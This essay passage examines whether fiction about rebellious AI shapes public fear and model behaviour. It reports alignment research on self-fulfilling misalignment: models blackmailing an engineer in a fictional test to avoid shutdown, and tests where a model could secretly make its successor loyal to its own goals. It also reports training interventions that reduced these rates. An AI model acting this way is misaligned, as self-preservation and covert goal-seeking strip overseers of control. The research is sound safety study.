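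The fact that an idea appeared in fiction doesn't show whether it will come true. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a novel published in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible. Wells had also written the most famous story about an invasion from Mars, but no such invasion has happened.

However, a belief that comes from fiction can be worthless as evidence. If people who have seen *The Terminator* would fear AI equally whether or not it is dangerous, their fear is not evidence either way, even if 73 per cent of people in a poll share it. Any good reasons for the belief are unaffected. For example, whether Hinton is right that AI is designing better AI does not depend on which films he has seen.

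Familiarity with the story is not good evidence for it either. The psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found in 1977 that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true after hearing them repeatedly, whether the statements were true or false. Someone who has watched dozens of fictional robots rebel may feel that conflict obviously follows when machines surpass their makers, and may not notice that the speech in *Mass Effect 3* gives no reason for it.

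### Can machines learn rebellion from stories?

Stories could also influence the machines. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes novels, plot summaries and decades of warnings about AI. In post-training, developers teach the model to behave as a helpful assistant. If the model learned in pretraining that artificial intelligences lie and scheme to survive, the assistant may do so too. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

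Anthropic thinks that portrayals of evil AI have affected how AI models behave. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

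Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's reasoning in *Teaching Claude Why*. At the time, nearly all of Claude's training in good behaviour was ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with tools. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which fits this explanation.

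Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on both stories about AI behaving admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents also persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers.

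Models seem to learn good behaviour much better when they see the reasons for it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples in which an assistant resisted temptation, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A story can also show such reasoning by narrating what a character thinks.

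All this shows that good stories help, but not that bad ones caused the damage, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. To test whether bad stories cause damage, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with and without them.

### Adding and removing the texts

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a fairly small language model. They trained one on ordinary internet text. For another, they removed about 9 per cent of the documents to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added millions of artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one version the AI in the added documents misbehaved, and in the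 other it considered misbehaving and decided against it.

They then gave each model thousands of situations with a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor, like Salib's paper-clip AI. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Some of the situations were like those in the added documents, and the rest were ones for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents.

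| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that what people write about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed far more than stories of rebellion. It also removed neutral and technical discussion, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the harm came from the stories.

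The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI is the more direct test, and it showed only a weak effect. Its misaligned choices rose by 6 percentage points, to 51 per cent, in situations like those in the documents, and did not rise in other situations. A model choosing at random would be misaligned half the time, so 51 per cent looks more like no preference than a preference for rebellion. The ordinary training text may already have contained so many examples of misbehaving AI that adding more made little difference.

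Adding examples of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, and it carried over to new situations. Tice and colleagues found no clear further benefit from also filtering out ordinary discussion of AI. Developers who worry about the influence of *The Terminator* therefore probably don't need to remove it from their training data, as long as they add enough better examples.

Later training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra examples of misbehaving AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But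 when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and had the resources for only one full training run of each version. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies use. Kutasov and colleagues tested much more capable models that could act, and they also found that good examples help, so the evidence for that result is stronger than the evidence for the claim about bad examples. Neither team showed that a model trained on good stories would stay well behaved if it became far more capable than its makers.

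### Can expecting a conflict cause one?

The story may influence people more than machines. TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* reports LeCun's claim that a small share of secondary-school pupils are depressed because they have read that AI will wipe out humanity, but he offers no figures. Pew found that 55 per cent of Americans under 30 are now more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group, but 73 per cent of them also expect it to reduce the number of jobs, which would be enough to explain their concern.

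Fear could also help start the conflict people are afraid of. The sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologists Mark Snyder and William Swann, people who expected a hostile opponent used a noise weapon against him more aggressively, and he became more hostile in return. The quarians made the same mistake with the geth, and a preventive war against machines would follow the same pattern. We don't know whether real machines would respond to distrust as Snyder and Swann's participants did.

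The clearest sign of such an effect so far is in the race between companies. Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. He also complains that developers use an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. If he is right, fear of dangerous AI has helped speed up its development. This is one former employee's account, but the people he describes closely resemble the pessimist in Conitzer's game, who joins in because an optimist is going ahead anyway.

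Fear can also make people careful enough to prevent what they fear. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. SBS reports that Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, have proposed a law that would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down. If measures like these prevent a disaster, sceptics will be able to say that the warnings were only science fiction.
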